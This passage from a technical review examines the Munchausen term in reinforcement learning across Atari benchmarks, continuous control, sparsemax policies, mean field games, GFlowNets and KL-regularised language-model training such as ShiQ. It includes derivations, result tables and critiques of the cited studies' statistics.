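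Statistical uncertainty is a bigger problem for that lead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined the results on 55 games, using three runs per game for M-IQN and five for Rainbow. They repeatedly drew new sets of runs at random from each game's existing runs, recalculated the overall score each time, and used the spread of these scores to calculate a confidence interval. The intervals for the median scores of M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped so much that the reported 15-point lead gives little evidence of a real difference.

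Overlapping intervals don't prove that two agents are equal, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a proper test needs an interval for the difference. But the true uncertainty was probably even greater than the intervals indicate, because the method used to compute them understates it when there are only three runs. In a separate study of 26 games with much shorter training, Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game, which few laboratories could afford when training for 200 million frames.

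Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This excludes extreme games such as Demon Attack but uses more of the data than a median does. Using best scores during training, Clark and colleagues report interquartile means of 2.18 for M-IQN and 1.85 for Rainbow, a lead of about 18% for M-IQN.

Rainbow does better than M-IQN on a different measure, the average shortfall below human level, with 0.200 against 0.224. But the best scores in Vieillard and colleagues' table put M-IQN ahead, with a shortfall of about 0.17 against 0.18 for Rainbow. M-IQN was probably better on typical games, but the data can't establish a clear advantage on the games that both agents played badly.

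In the same analysis, Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals for DQN with Adam and C51 also overlapped substantially. If changing the optimiser was enough to bring DQN level with C51, M-DQN's narrow lead over C51 is not strong evidence for the Munchausen term. A reviewer of Vieillard and colleagues' paper had asked whether advantage learning also beat C51, which would make M-DQN the second such agent.

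### More runs on smaller games

Smaller tasks allow many more runs. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) tested the Munchausen agents on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 100 runs each, and on the five MinAtar games, with 10 runs each. On the control tasks, neither M-DQN nor M-IQN improved much on the agent it modifies. On MinAtar, M-DQN seemed to do better than DQN, but M-IQN did not clearly improve on IQN.

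This matches the results on the full Atari games, where M-DQN gained much more over its base agent than M-IQN did over its own. Obando-Ceron and Castro trained all their MinAtar agents with Adam, so the optimiser can't explain M-DQN's advantage there.

They then added the other parts of Rainbow to the Munchausen agents. They couldn't get M-DQN to work with C51 or double Q-learning, so their Munchausen Rainbow lacked both. On the control tasks it did worse than the same agent without the Munchausen term, but a version built on IQN sometimes did better. On MinAtar the Munchausen agents had an advantage on Asterix, Breakout and Space Invaders, but not on Freeway or Seaquest.

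Double Q-learning has no obvious role in M-DQN. It reduces overestimation by using one network to select the best next action and another to estimate that action's value. M-DQN averages over all next actions instead of selecting one, so Clark and colleagues treat double Q-learning as obsolete once an agent uses the Munchausen target.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that the loss function affects how strong the DQN baseline is. They compared DQN trained with Adam and a squared error against DQN trained with RMSProp and the Huber loss on all 60 Atari games, with five runs each, and Adam with the squared error was far better. M-DQN and the agents in its ablation used Adam with the Huber loss, so even DQN with Adam was probably not the strongest simple baseline. The squared error might have helped M-DQN too, so it is hard to predict how the comparison would change.

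### A later agent that keeps the term

BTR, the agent in *Beyond The Rainbow*, uses the Munchausen term in a much stronger system. Clark and colleagues added six components to Rainbow: a larger image-processing network called Impala, a pooling layer that shrinks its output, spectral normalisation to stabilise training, IQN, the Munchausen target, and 64 copies of the game running in parallel. BTR trains on 200 million frames of a game in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop.

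Its interquartile mean on the 60 games is 7.4, more than three times M-IQN's, and it matches or beats the human score on 52 of them. Two agents with memory, MEME and DreamerV3, reach 9.6 but need far more computation. On these figures, M-IQN's 2020 record is far below the current standard, even for a desktop machine.

Clark and colleagues kept the original α, τ and clip in BTR, although much else had changed. BTR uses a discount factor of 0.997 instead of 0.99 and updates its target network every 32,000 decisions instead of every 8,000. At α = 0.9, the weight of an old estimate therefore halves after about 210,000 decisions, four times as many as in M-DQN. The same values worked in this very different agent, which suggests that they are not especially fragile, but this doesn't replace testing other values.

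To measure each component's contribution, Clark and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained the remaining agent on five games, with four seeds. The Impala network mattered most, raising the interquartile mean by 142%. Most other components had smaller effects, but the Munchausen target and IQN made a large difference in games that need precise control. On Phoenix, where the player has to slip between many projectiles, they examined the trained agents more closely:

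| Measure on Phoenix | BTR | BTR without the Munchausen target |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 330,000 | 184,000 |
| Score with 1% random moves | 194,000 | 70,000 |
| Score with altered colours | 212,000 | 85,000 |
| Average action gap | 0.282 | 0.055 |
| States where one training step changes the best action | 3.8% | 11.0% |

The 95% intervals for the two scores in normal play are 282,000 to 377,000 and 116,000 to 251,000, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The action gap is about five times as wide with the Munchausen target, which is less than the tenfold increase in the exact theory.

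The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to testing the KL explanation. A penalty on moving away from the previous policy should make the preferred action change less often, and removing the Munchausen target nearly tripled how often it changed. The table doesn't measure exactly what the implicit penalty acts on, since it records changes after a single training step, while the penalty compares policies from successive target networks, which are 500 steps apart in BTR. A wider action gap would also make these changes rarer, so the measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

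Removing IQN cut the rate of changes to 0.5%, but the score also fell, to 187,000, so fewer changes don't always mean better play. Clark and colleagues suggest that the full agent's moderate rate avoids harming learning and may even help exploration.

Clark and colleagues describe the Munchausen component as including both the bonus and the softmax next-state value. Removing the component may change both, so the result isolates the bonus less cleanly than a comparison with Soft-DQN at the matching temperature would.

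Phoenix also shows how much the effect depends on the rest of the agent. It was one of the games in the 2020 experiments where M-DQN (best score 5,140) did worse than DQN (5,651), and M-IQN was less than 4% ahead of IQN. All four agents scored below the human level of 7,243. BTR plays far above that level, and its score was 79% higher with the same Munchausen target and settings. This may be because precise choices between similar actions matter only once an agent can see the projectiles clearly and survive long enough to face many of them.

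## Experiments in continuous control, large games and structured sampling

An Atari agent chooses from at most 18 actions, so it can compute its softmax policy exactly. A robot that sets the torque of each joint has infinitely many actions, so ln π becomes the logarithm of a probability density, which has no upper limit. In this setting, the agent could not improve with the plain Munchausen term until Iwaki bounded it.

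### Continuous actions

Iwaki's agent, Mirror Descent Actor Critic (MDAC), builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control that uses an entropy bonus but no KL penalty. A critic network estimates action values. An actor network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over actions, and training moves this Gaussian towards the softmax of the critic's values. The greedy step is therefore only approximate, whereas the equivalence with an explicit KL penalty requires it to be exact.

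MDAC adds ατ ln π(a|s) to the critic's target. Iwaki sets the Munchausen coefficient α to 1 − (1−γ)², which is 0.9999 at γ = 0.99. The agent adjusts τ during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target. Iwaki writes β for α and α for τ.

Without a bound, this agent learned poorly on six simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, because the log-density can be extremely negative. For example, if the actor has narrowed its distribution for one joint to a standard deviation of 0.0067, the smallest that Iwaki allows in most runs, the log-density is 4.1 at the mean but −106 for an action only 0.1 away. The critic computes the Munchausen term from old actions in the replay buffer, many of which the current policy would almost never take. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the log-density terms soon became much larger in magnitude than the reward. The Munchausen term grew faster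 than the entropy term, which uses a fresh action from the current policy.

The automatic adjustment of τ made matters worse. As the policy narrowed, its log-density rose, and the adjustment raised τ. The larger τ inflated both log-density terms, which spoiled the critic's estimates and kept the policy narrow. Raising the minimum standard deviation to 0.135 did not stop this.

Iwaki's remedy passes both terms through a function that limits their size, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which always lies between −1 and 1:

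r + α tanh(τ ln π(a|s)) + γ ( q(s′,a′) − tanh(τ ln π(a′|s′)) )

M-DQN clips only the first of these terms, and Iwaki's convergence proof for exact M-VI covers that case. If the agent also bounds the next-state term, the proof requires ατ KL(π_{k+1}||π_k) to be at least as large, at every update, as the discounted entropy bonus that the bound removes from the next state. This is hard to guarantee late in training because the KL divergence shrinks as the policy settles. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so MDAC could still converge without it.

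Bounding the Munchausen term limits the damage from wrongly ranked actions, as it does in advantage learning. Bounding the next-state term often reduces a smaller source of error. This analysis assumes a table of values and a fixed τ, so it doesn't cover the runaway temperature that caused much of the trouble.

Iwaki trained each agent ten times per robot, for three million steps (one million on the easier Hopper), and combined the scores with an interquartile mean. Bounding both terms worked better than bounding only the Munchausen term or neither. Among the bounding functions, dividing τ ln π by 10 before clipping it to between −1 and 1 worked better than clipping it directly, and keeping only its sign worked worst. On HalfCheetah, the clip rarely took effect after division by 10, but without the division it often did, so very different actions received the same bonus.

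Dividing by 10 also changes the regularisation. Wherever the clip is inactive, the Munchausen term is a tenth of its nominal size, while the actor is still trained towards a softmax at temperature τ. The earlier algebra then gives a KL weight of about 0.1τ and an entropy weight of about 0.9τ. In the exact scheme, each update would carry forward a tenth of the previous estimate instead of 99.99%. Averaging over a long history is therefore unlikely to explain how well this version performed.

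With the divided clip, MDAC overtook SAC and the unregularised TD3 on the combined MuJoCo score. Iwaki then compared it with SAC on five harder tasks with a simulated dog, using 30 runs of five million steps. MDAC tended to score higher, but Iwaki concedes that the combined result is statistically weak. SAC's performance often declined during training, and MDAC's declined less. Iwaki suggests that the implicit KL penalty reduced the decline, but didn't test this separately. Iwaki also suggests trying other mirror descent methods for tasks that need precise control over how far the policy moves, because the Munchausen term controls this only loosely once networks approximate the values.

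### Policies that rule out actions

Sparsemax can give an action a probability of exactly zero, which is useful if some actions are unsafe:

π(a|s) = max( q(s,a)/τ − c(s), 0 )

The number c(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, sparsemax gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.1, it gives the second action a probability of 0, while softmax would still give it 0.27.

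The policy's probabilities are already linear in the values of the actions it keeps, so taking their logarithm distorts the differences in value that the Munchausen term is meant to store. Zhu and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to the probability so that the logarithm is defined for dropped actions, which have probability zero. Every dropped action then gets a logarithm of −18.4, whether it was slightly worse than the rest or far worse.

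Their repair uses a family of generalised logarithms with an index, usually written q but here m to avoid confusion with action values:

ln_m(x) = (x^(m−1) − 1)/(m−1)

As m approaches 1, this formula becomes the ordinary logarithm. Sparsemax corresponds to m = 2, where the formula reduces to x − 1. The new bonus is therefore ατ(π(a|s) − 1). For actions with nonzero probability, this equals α times the action's value minus a baseline, as the original bonus does for softmax. For actions with zero probability, the bonus is −ατ, which limits the penalty much as the clip does in M-DQN.

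Zhu and colleagues conclude that the new bonus implies a penalty on the Tsallis KL divergence, a generalisation of the ordinary KL divergence, but their derivation contains a mistake in an exponent. For sparsemax, the correct algebra gives Σ π_{k+1}(π_{k+1} − π_k), which can be negative and so can't be a divergence. If the policy moves from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is −0.06.

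The greedy step does still contain a genuine penalty. Sparsemax maximises expected value plus τ/2 times Σ π(1−π), which is the Tsallis entropy for m = 2. Let q′_k = q_k − ατ(π_k − 1), as in the proof for softmax. Completing the square then gives

Σ π q_k + (τ/2) Σ π(1−π) = Σ π q′_k − (ατ/2) Σ (π − π_k)² + ((1−α)τ/2) Σ π(1−π) + a constant

The sums are over actions, and the constant doesn't depend on π. The bonus therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one, but in squared distance.

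Zhu and colleagues tested the repair in 50 trials each on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards. Agents with the ordinary logarithm failed on both tasks, while the repaired agent solved them and beat a sparsemax agent without any Munchausen term. On ten full Atari games, with three runs each, agents with the ordinary logarithm had nearly flat learning curves, but the repaired version learned.

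It is less clear whether the repaired agent benefits from averaging past estimates. On LunarLander and Acrobot, Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.0025 and τ to 10, so each update carries forward only 0.25% of the previous estimate, and the bonus never falls below −0.025. Averaging can therefore explain little of the improvement over the agent without the bonus. All three agents also used these settings, which may not have suited the agent with the ordinary logarithm.

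In an empty 16-by-16 grid world, the repaired sparsemax agent reached the best score sooner than the original softmax M-DQN, but M-DQN learned faster when Zhu and colleagues added moving obstacles. They suggest that sparsemax assigns less probability to useless actions in the empty grid, and that the more varied behaviour of softmax helps when there are obstacles to avoid.

*Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* adds the advantage directly, measured from the policy's average value. This works for any index, including those for which the policy has no exact formula. With an index of 1.5, halfway between softmax and sparsemax, this agent reached the best score on CartPole and LunarLander, while agents with the logarithm or no bonus scored close to the minimum. With an index of 2.5, it did not reach the best score on CartPole. On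 MinAtar, with three runs per game, the sparsemax version performed about as well as softmax M-DQN, so the main reason to choose it would be that it can exclude actions.

### Games with very large populations

In a mean field game, each player responds to the population's distribution over states, for example by avoiding crowded places. A policy is an equilibrium if, when everyone uses it, no player can do better against the resulting distribution by switching to another. Researchers measure distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the most that one player could gain by switching policies while everyone else kept the current one.

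The obvious algorithm, in which the whole population repeatedly adopts the best response to its current distribution, often oscillates because everyone leaves a crowded place at once and crowds the next one. Online mirror descent avoids this by changing the policy gradually. At each iteration it evaluates the current policy, adds the resulting action values to a running sum, and takes a softmax of the sum. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, proved that a continuous-time version converges to equilibrium under monotonicity conditions, which roughly require that crowding makes a state less attractive. They solved games with hundreds of billions of states, and the method converged much faster than fictitious play, an older algorithm that averages past distributions.

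The running sum is easy to keep in a table but not in a neural network, because adding two networks' weights doesn't add their outputs. A network could learn to approximate the sum, but this would introduce errors on top of those in the values. Laurière and colleagues use the Munchausen term so that a single network learns the sum directly. Their algorithm resembles M-DQN, except that the environment changes whenever the policy does. Each iteration computes the population's distribution under the current policy, trains the network with that distribution fixed, and then updates the policy.

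With α = 1, the values of bad actions kept falling, which caused numerical errors near equilibrium even when the values were stored in a table. Laurière and colleagues therefore allow α below 1, which is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus of weight (1−α)τ to the game. This keeps the values finite but, unlike exact online mirror descent, shifts the equilibrium slightly.

They tested it on five games:

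| Game | States | Time steps | What players want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 | 50 | To avoid infection without isolating too much |
| Linear-quadratic | 100 positions on a line | 10 | To stay near the population's average |
| Four rooms | 10 × 10 grid | 40 | To avoid crowds |
| Maze | 20 × 20 grid | 100 | To reach a target, with a higher cost for moving through crowds |
| Chase | 5 × 5 grid, three populations | 10 | To catch one population and escape another |

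The Munchausen algorithm reached lower exploitability than the four alternatives on all five games. The next best was a deep version of fictitious play, which requires a growing buffer of past actions. On the epidemic game, only these two methods reduced exploitability during training. Laurière and colleagues show results for each method's best settings, and only as curves.

One of the weaker alternatives regularises each new policy towards a fixed reference policy instead of the previous policy. Its poor results agree with the theory, since a fixed reference policy leaves a permanent bias. However, this method also computes a best response at each iteration instead of evaluating the current policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of reference policy.

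These experiments tested the method on large populations but not on large state spaces. The biggest game, the maze, has 400 positions and 100 time steps, or about 40,000 combinations, compared with the hundreds of billions of states that Perolat and colleagues handled with exact calculations. Laurière and colleagues also computed the population's distribution exactly, which isolates the learning errors but avoids the problem of estimating the distribution in a larger game. Even with these small state spaces, the four-room game required a neural network for good results, because a linear function could not represent the policy well.

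*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* later extended the approach to policies that depend on the population's current distribution. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) also uses such policies, in games where random shocks affect all players together.

### Sampling in proportion to a reward

In drug discovery, a varied set of good candidates is more useful than the single molecule with the highest predicted score, because the prediction may be wrong. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's reward and Z is the unknown sum of all objects' rewards.

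Soft Q-learning has a softmax policy, but it samples sequences of steps, rather than the objects they build, in proportion to reward. With a final reward of ln R(x), an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting, each sequence that builds an object x has probability proportional to R(x), so objects that can be built in several ways are sampled too often. If two sequences lead to one molecule and only one leads to another, the first molecule appears twice as often as it should relative to the second.

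Tiapkin and colleagues correct this with intermediate rewards. They choose a backward policy P_B(s|s′), which gives the probability that a partly built object s′ came from s, and reward each step from s to s′ with ln P_B(s|s′). The probability of a whole sequence is then proportional to R(x) times the product of its backward probabilities. These products sum to 1 over all the sequences that build a given object, so the object's total probability is R(x)/Z. An earlier attempt to use entropy-regularised methods set the intermediate rewards to zero, used other entropy weights and produced biased results.

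The new rewards also give the value function a precise meaning. If a policy π generates sequences with distribution p_π, and the ideal distribution is p∗, the value of π at the start is

ln Z − KL(p_π||p∗)

Increasing the value by any amount reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence between the distributions of finished objects can't be larger than this KL divergence, so a policy with nearly the best value also samples objects in nearly the right proportions.

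In a game, the entropy bonus left at the end of training is a bias that a larger α helps reduce. In a GFlowNet, however, the final entropy weight must be exactly 1. M-VI converges to an entropy weight of (1−α)τ, so Tiapkin and colleagues set τ = 1/(1−α). At α = 0.9, this gives τ = 10 and a KL weight of 9. No temperature works at α = 1. The formula in their main text is correct, but the pseudocode in their appendix gives 1 − 1/(1−α), which is negative for any α between 0 and 1.

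Suppose two objects have rewards of 2 and 1, and only one sequence builds each. The correct policy chooses the first object 67% of the time. If the agent used α = 0.9 but left τ at 1, its final entropy weight would be 0.1, and it would choose the first object with odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 99.9% of the time. The path correction would also fail, so an object with two equally likely sequences would appear 512 times less often than an equally rewarded object with one.

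With the correct τ, α affects only how the agent approaches the target. In this example, starting from equal values, soft Q-learning reaches a probability of 67% after one exact update. With α = 0.9, the probability is 52% after the first update and reaches 65% after 22 updates. This slower convergence is worthwhile only if averaging cancels enough error in the estimates.

At τ = 10, M-DQN's lower limit of −1 on τ ln π would clip the term for every action with a probability below 0.905. On Atari the clip mostly affects actions the agent would never take, but here it would change the distribution the agent is meant to learn. Tiapkin and colleagues include a clip in their algorithm, but its limit would have to be far looser than the Atari value.

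The experiments compared M-DQN with three established training methods. Detailed balance checks probabilities one step at a time, trajectory balance over whole sequences, and subtrajectory balance over parts of sequences. The first test used two- and four-dimensional grids, which were small enough that the correct distribution could be computed. When every method used a uniform backward policy, M-DQN converged fastest, averaged over three runs. The established methods can also learn their backward policy, which the theory behind M-DQN doesn't cover. When they did, subtrajectory balance was sometimes faster than M-DQN, but the other two remained slower.

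In the second test, the agents assembled molecules intended to bind to a protein. There were about 10¹⁶ states, with 100 to 2,000 possible actions in each. Tiapkin and colleagues measured the correlation between the logarithm of a molecule's reward and the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy. M-DQN did better than detailed balance and trajectory balance, and about as well as subtrajectory balance, though it did slightly worse than the latter at one setting of the reward. It also found more distinct groups of high-reward molecules than any of the others.

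The last test used strings of 120 bits, with higher rewards for strings close to any of 60 hidden targets. The agents could fill in blocks of the string in any order, and Tiapkin and colleagues varied the block size. M-DQN had a correlation between reward and probability at least as high as every other method's, except at a block size of six, where subtrajectory balance had a higher one. M-DQN found about as many targets as trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance did, and more than detailed balance.

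These results show that M-DQN can compete with specialised methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the Munchausen term. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that detailed balance is nearly the same as soft Q-learning with a particular network design and no replay buffer or target network. M-DQN had both, and its replay buffer favoured transitions with large errors, so these could explain part of its lead over detailed balance. Soft-DQN is a closer comparison because it uses the same training procedure without the Munchausen term. Tiapkin and colleagues report that M-DQN outperformed the other entropy-regularised methods they tried, which is some evidence that the term helps even when the goal is to match a distribution.

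## Language models: a fixed reference model as a log-policy bonus

A language model builds a response one token at a time, much as a GFlowNet builds a molecule piece by piece. Unlike a GFlowNet, it usually starts reinforcement learning with a policy worth keeping, so researchers add a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of that policy, the reference model π_ref. In soft Q-learning, this penalty becomes a log-policy bonus that uses log π_ref where the Munchausen term uses the log of the current policy.

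### Tokens as actions

In a language model, the state s is the prompt plus every token (a word or part of a word) so far, and the action a is the next token. The next state is s with a appended, so the transition is deterministic except when a user or tool replies. The network outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the policy is the softmax of these logits. This softmax can be computed exactly even over 100,000 tokens, as it can over 18 joystick moves.

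The reward is often a single number, R(x,y), for the whole response y to a prompt x. Responses have a maximum length, so the discount factor can safely be 1. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[ R(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) )

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum, over tokens, of ln π(a|s) − ln π_ref(a|s). The policy that maximises J follows from the general formula for an anchor:

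π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate, so a practical method has to avoid computing it exactly.

### What the penalty protects

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, interpret this optimum, π∗, as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(R/β) is the likelihood of success given the response. Their models write programs, which earn a reward of 0 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. When β is small, π∗ is roughly the reference model's distribution restricted to programs that pass every test.

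Cohen and colleagues set β to 1/ln(100,000), or about 0.087, which makes a failed program 100,000 times less likely relative to a successful one than under the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, π∗ solves it 99.9% of the time. Any two correct programs keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that wrote the same correct program every time would be just as good.

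So the penalty preserves what the reference model has learned that the reward doesn't measure. Jaques, Gu and colleagues used it for this reason in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a recurrent network on melodies, then fine-tuned it with rewards for following rules of music theory. The rules cover only part of what makes a melody good, so a frozen copy of the original network supplied the rest. Listeners found the results more pleasing than the original network's melodies.

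Training may not reach this optimum, however. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β can make a model's responses less varied when its network can't represent π∗ exactly. The optimiser must then choose among imperfect policies, and a small β gives accuracy far more weight than closeness to π_ref. At β = 0.002, for example, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets 5 units of KL divergence. Discarding all but 1/148 of the reference model's correct responses, measured by probability, adds about that much divergence.

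KL(π||π_ref) averages over the trained model's outputs, so a kind of answer that the model has stopped giving adds nothing to it. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref||π), penalises missing answers. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both and found that raising β sharply reduced KL(π||π_ref), while KL(π_ref||π) fell much more slowly.

Increasing β also has drawbacks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is already capable, but lowers training accuracy and may hold back a weak model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes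 mode collapse to the reward objective, which the penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

### From the reference model to the Munchausen term

The objective gives each token a net reward of

r − β ( ln π − ln π_ref ) = ( r + β ln π_ref ) − β ln π

The bracket on the right is a new reward, and −β ln π averages to an entropy bonus of weight β. A KL penalty towards π_ref is therefore the same as soft Q-learning at temperature β with β ln π_ref added to the reward:

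q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β ln π_ref(a|s) + γβ ln Σ_a′ exp(q(s′,a′)/β)

The policy is the softmax of q at temperature β. Now replace π_ref with the current policy at every update, and write τ for β:

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + γτ ln Σ_a′ exp(q_k(s′,a′)/τ)

This is M-VI with α = 1.

The fixed-reference and previous-policy versions were both published before 2020. Jaques and colleagues derived the fixed-reference version as a generalisation of Ψ-learning, a 2012 method by Rawlik and colleagues, and note that the original used the policy from the previous iteration as its anchor. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, prove the fixed-reference result for language models and credit the Munchausen paper with the same change of variable for the previous policy.

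Jaques and colleagues also tried adding ln π_ref to the reward in ordinary Q-learning, which uses a hard maximum. This version has no entropy bonus, so its optimal policy is deterministic. To get varied melodies, they had to sample from a softmax of the values after training. Like the Munchausen term, the bonus becomes a KL penalty only when the update also subtracts the logarithm of the new policy.

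### A target with both anchors

A language model could use both bonuses at once. Neither the Munchausen paper nor *ShiQ* gives such a target, so what follows is a derivation from the algebra above, with no experiment behind it. Let the reference model take the share 1 − α that belongs to entropy in M-VI:

q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + ατ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + (1−α)τ ln π_ref(a|s) + γ E[ V_k(s′) ]

As before, V_k is the log-sum-exp of q_k at temperature τ, and π_{k+1} is the softmax of q_k. To see what the update penalises, remove both bonuses from q_k:

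q′_k = q_k − ατ ln π_k − (1−α)τ ln π_ref

Substituting this into the greedy step gives, for any policy π,

Σ_a π q_k + τH(π) = Σ_a π q′_k − ατ KL(π||π_k) − (1−α)τ KL(π||π_ref)

The same substitution puts both penalties into the value of the next state. With α = 0, only the reference-model penalty remains, which gives the standard language-model objective. If π_ref is uniform, the update gives the same policies as M-VI.

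Once the policy converges, the penalty towards the previous policy vanishes, and the penalty towards the reference model π_ref has weight (1−α)τ. Matching the standard objective therefore requires τ = β/(1−α), the same correction that Tiapkin and colleagues made for GFlowNets. Raising α while keeping τ at β would weaken the penalty towards π_ref.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The correct one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10% under π_ref, and the wrong one has a reward of 0. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy is correct 85.8% of the time. The table gives the probability of the correct response after exact updates starting from π_ref.

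| Updates | Reference only (α = 0, τ = 0.25) | Both anchors (α = 0.9, τ = 2.5) | Previous policy only (α = 1, τ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 85.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 60.1% | 85.8% |
| 20 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 99.7% |
| Limit | 85.8% | 85.8% | 100% |

With both anchors, the policy approaches the standard optimum slowly, as it did in the GFlowNet example. If the previous policy is the only anchor, the policy reaches that optimum at the tenth update and then moves past it, so stopping at that update would have the same effect as a fixed penalty. The match is exact only because the problem has a single step and no errors.

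### ShiQ's changes to the Bellman equation

Most reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the policy directly. A 2025 survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, notes that value-based methods are not a main component of the usual training frameworks. Clavier and colleagues, including Pietquin and Geist from the Munchausen paper, developed ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") to make Q-learning practical for these models. ShiQ treats the logits as action values and makes three changes to the Bellman equation.

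The first change is the one derived above. In the usual form of the equation, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), so generating text would require running both models and keeping track of β. Moving ln π_ref into the logits ℓ removes the need for this:

β ℓ(s,a) = r(s,a) + β ln π_ref(a|s) + γβ v(s′)

Here v(s) is the log-sum-exp of the logits in state s, at temperature 1. The trained model generates text from the softmax of its own logits, like any other language model.

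The second change deals with initialisation. Training naturally starts from the reference model's logits, ℓ_ref, which give exactly the right policy when the reward is zero but generally don't satisfy the Bellman equation. Adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the softmax unchanged, so ordinary training on text doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, whereas the Bellman equation links the levels in successive states. If v_ref is 12 in one state and 15 in the next, the equation is off by 3β at γ = 1 even though the policy is already optimal. Training to reduce this error might damage the policy.

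*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that logits from next-token training already are soft action values, which is compatible with the claim above despite the apparent conflict. Any set of logits satisfies a soft Bellman equation for some reward, because we can define the reward as whatever makes the two sides equal. *LC-ERD* recovers a reward from the logits in this way, whereas Clavier and colleagues need action values for a reward that someone else has chosen.

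They solve the problem by measuring everything relative to the reference model:

β ( ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a) ) = r(s,a) + γβ ( v(s′) − v_ref(s′) )

With zero reward, the reference logits now satisfy the equation exactly. The change is a form of reward shaping. It adds terms that cancel along a trajectory, so the optimal policy stays the same.

The last change speeds up learning from a reward that arrives only at the end. An equation that links neighbouring tokens passes this reward back by about one token per update, so the first token of a 500-token response would have to wait for about 500 updates. Adding up the equations from token t to the end cancels the intermediate values:

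β ( v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ) = Σ_{j≥t} γ^{j−t} ( r_j − β ln( π(a_j|s_j)/π_ref(a_j|s_j) ) )

The ShiQ loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, summed over every starting token t. The equation holds along any response, whichever model generated it, so ShiQ can learn from old data without correcting for how likely the current policy was to produce it.

ShiQ doesn't use the Munchausen term, although Clavier and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for Soft-DQN and for the change of variable. They reject a target network because it would be a third large model in memory, and they adjust the logits on both sides of the equation at once. A Munchausen term needs a frozen copy of the latest policy, and without that copy there is no sequence of past estimates to average.

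### What the ShiQ experiments found

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on a choice among three actions with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The training data came mostly from the worst action. At β = 0.5 and with a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives the actions probabilities of about 70%, 26% and 4%. ShiQ found this policy, as did contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which compares pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns only from which of two responses is better, converged to a biased policy.

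The next test was a 5-by-5 grid. When the only reward was 7 at the far corner, all three methods reached it. When there was a reward of 4 along the way and 3 at the corner, only ShiQ consistently collected both. It was the only method that used the position of each reward, so it should do well on this kind of problem.

The language experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, trained only on existing responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. A separately trained reward model scored its new responses to 128 held-out prompts. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model, while DPO and another baseline covered a narrower range of rewards. ShiQ's advantage over CoPG is that it doesn't need paired responses, which is useful when data is scarce.

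ShiQ performed worse without its correction for the initial logits, and a version that linked only neighbouring tokens failed to pass the reward back to earlier tokens properly. A version with one squared error per response, instead of one per token, did as well as the full method, so the token-level loss had no visible benefit when the reward came at the end of the response.

ShiQ had its clearest success on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software tools over several turns and earns rewards along the way. It outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, but the test set had only 40 examples, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The simpler loss, here with a squared error for each turn, again did as well as the full one. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model and has no specific defence against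 exploiting a flawed one.

### One equation for a whole response

The sequence-level version of ShiQ has several close relatives. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π∗ gives

R(x,y) = V(x) + β Σ_t ln( π∗(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

where V(x) = β ln Z(x) is the soft value of the prompt. A model that satisfies this equation for every response is optimal, so the remaining difficulty is the intractable V(x).

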